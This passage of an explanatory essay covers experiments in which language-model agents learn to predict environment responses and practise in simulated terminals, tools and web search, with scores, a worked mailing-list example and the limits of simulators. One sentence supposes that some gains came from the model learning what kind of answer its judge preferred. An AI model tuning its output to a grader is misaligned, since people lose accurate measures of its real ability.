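To find out whether the skill spreads, the team took a model without this training and gave it only the third stage, using only terminal sessions. Its predictions improved everywhere:

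| Environment | Before | After practice on terminals |
|---|---|---|
| Terminals | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software projects | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| External tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The team concludes that the model learned something general about how systems respond to actions. That may be part of the explanation, but the gains in the other environments appeared within the first ten training steps, and terminal sessions can't teach a model much about the contents of the web. Some of the improvement may have come from learning what kind of answer the judge preferred. The scores also measure how well a model predicts, which isn't necessarily how well it completes tasks.

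A second experiment did measure that. The team trained a model only to predict responses, then had it carry out tasks without any further training. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on terminal tasks and from 64.5% to 67.9% on fixing software. Its score on a test of everyday digital chores, such as scheduling and sorting email, rose from 53.6 to 64.9, although the prediction training had included no tasks of that kind.

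One task shows how prediction can help. The model had to set up a mailing list on a server that kept rejecting messages because it didn't recognise the recipient. Before training, the model acted as if the server chose a delivery route before checking the recipient, so it kept changing the routes until it ran out of time. After training, it correctly treated the check as the first step and fixed the list of recipients. Across many such tasks, the share of its explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

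### When the simulator is wrong

Suppose the untrained model had been the simulator in that task. Its imaginary server would have accepted the message once the routes were changed, and an agent practising on it would have earned a reward for a repair that fails on every real server. More practice would only have made the agent surer of the mistake, as with a Go program whose simulator lacks the *ko* rule. Long sessions make such mistakes hard to avoid. If a simulator gets each response right 95% of the time, a session of 29 turns, the average for external tools in the team's data, will be free of errors only

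$$0.95^{29} \approx 23\%$$

of the time.

In some of the Qwen Team's experiments, simulated practice helped little. An agent that practised on simulated tools fell from 32.4% to 31.5% on one test and rose only from 21.5% to 24.6% on another. The team then gave the simulator descriptions of information it lacked, such as the contents of a database and who had permission to change them. They also instructed it to make tasks harder, for instance by returning incomplete results. After practising with this simulator, the agent scored 36.1% and 33.8% on the same tests. The descriptions came from recorded sessions with real tools, so the improvement depended on information already collected from the domain.

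Simulated web search may also teach an agent falsehoods, because the simulator will invent plausible facts. To avoid this, the team set the practice tasks in obviously fictional worlds, such as a 2030 in which 430 people have moved to Mars. The agent has to search because it can't answer from memory, and it is unlikely to learn what it finds as fact about the real world.

Training with the simulator raised the agent's score from 34.0 to 50.3 on a test of gathering information from the real web. A copy that practised with a live search engine reached 45.6 in the same early part of training. The simulator therefore did better than the domain itself, probably because the team had told it to leave the full answer out of its search summaries. The agent learned to open the pages, and its page visits rose from 2.5 to 4.0 per task. Visits by the copy with the live search engine fell to 1.5 per task,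 because real summaries often contained enough information.

In effect, the agent had learned to expect search summaries to leave out the answer, though real ones often include it. The designers had introduced this inaccuracy on purpose, and it was useful because the test rewarded thoroughness. But an agent would learn an accidental error just as readily, and fictional settings don't prevent errors about how a system behaves. To find such errors, the designers would have to try the agent on the real system.

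It's also unclear how anyone would build such a simulator for Patel's harder examples. A terminal responds within seconds, so a company can record millions of sessions. There have been far fewer Senate campaigns, and the records of each one show what happened after the candidate's choices, but not what would have happened after different ones.
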